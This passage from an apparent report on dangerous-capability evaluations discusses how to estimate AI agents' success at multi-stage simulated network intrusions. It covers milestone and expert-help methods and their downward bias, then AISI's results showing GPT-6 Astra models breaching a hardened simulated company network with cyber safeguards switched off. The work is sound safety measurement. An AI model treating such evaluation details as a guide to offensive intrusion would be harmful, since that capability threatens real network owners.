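In the other method, the agent suggests N possible next moves at each stage and an expert picks the best. If the agent finishes with this help, the evaluator discounts the success by assuming the agent would have made the expert's choice only one time in N. With ten suggestions at each of four stages, the agent's estimated chance of finishing without help is 1 in 10,000.

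Later that year, Højmark and colleagues found that both methods reduce the noise in the estimate but introduce bias. The milestone method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks. The expert method underestimated them on every task they tried, and by a larger margin.

Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can underestimate how often an agent completes the whole task. Suppose that on half its runs an agent understands the system and passes each of five stages 90% of the time, and on the other half it misunderstands and passes each stage 10% of the time. Measured separately, every stage has a success rate of 50%, so the milestone estimate is 3%. The true success rate is 30%, because a run that passes the first stage is probably one where the agent understands the system and will do well on later stages too. The expert method can also give an underestimate, since several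 of the agent's suggestions might have worked. Underestimates are a particular problem for a safety threshold because they can make an agent that has crossed it appear to be below it.

An agent's average progress can also overstate its chance of finishing. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which is consistent with every step having about a 4.6% chance of stopping a run. At that rate, 22% of runs would finish all 32 steps, yet none of Opus 4.6's ten attempts did. This could be bad luck, since ten such runs would all fall short about 8% of the time, but the steps also take unequal amounts of work. The best run in AISI's paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimates an expert would need for all 32.

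The beta-distribution method of Kazdan and colleagues is more recent and avoids multiplying stages. But it cannot distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one, which is a serious drawback for a developer claiming that an ability is absent.

### Success in every completed run

By December 2026, AISI's newest simulation had produced a much clearer result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that is better defended than earlier ones and lacks their deliberately planted weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

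Twelve successes in twelve runs put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding that run gives a lower bound of 76%, and counting it as a failure gives 66%, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion. The gap between models is so wide that four runs each would have been enough to establish a difference (p = 0.03). GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can't do. If it also had 12 runs, its success rate could still be as high as 22%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 runs, which would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 per run.

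The five hours in the headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run out of 12. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the model's median time was 15.4 hours. The fastest time tends to fall as evaluators add runs, so it is a poor basis for comparing models, though it shows how quickly a defender might have to react.

A setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended. Extra runs can't average out an error that affects them all. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed, the access alone was not enough to break in, but the GPT-6 models might have succeeded less often without it. Repeating the test with the correct access would be a better way to find out than any statistical adjustment. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public versions allow.

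Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch, about two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI considers that those results support the rating for both models, but Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets, and the threshold mentions "hardened" systems without defining them, so it is compatible with both findings.
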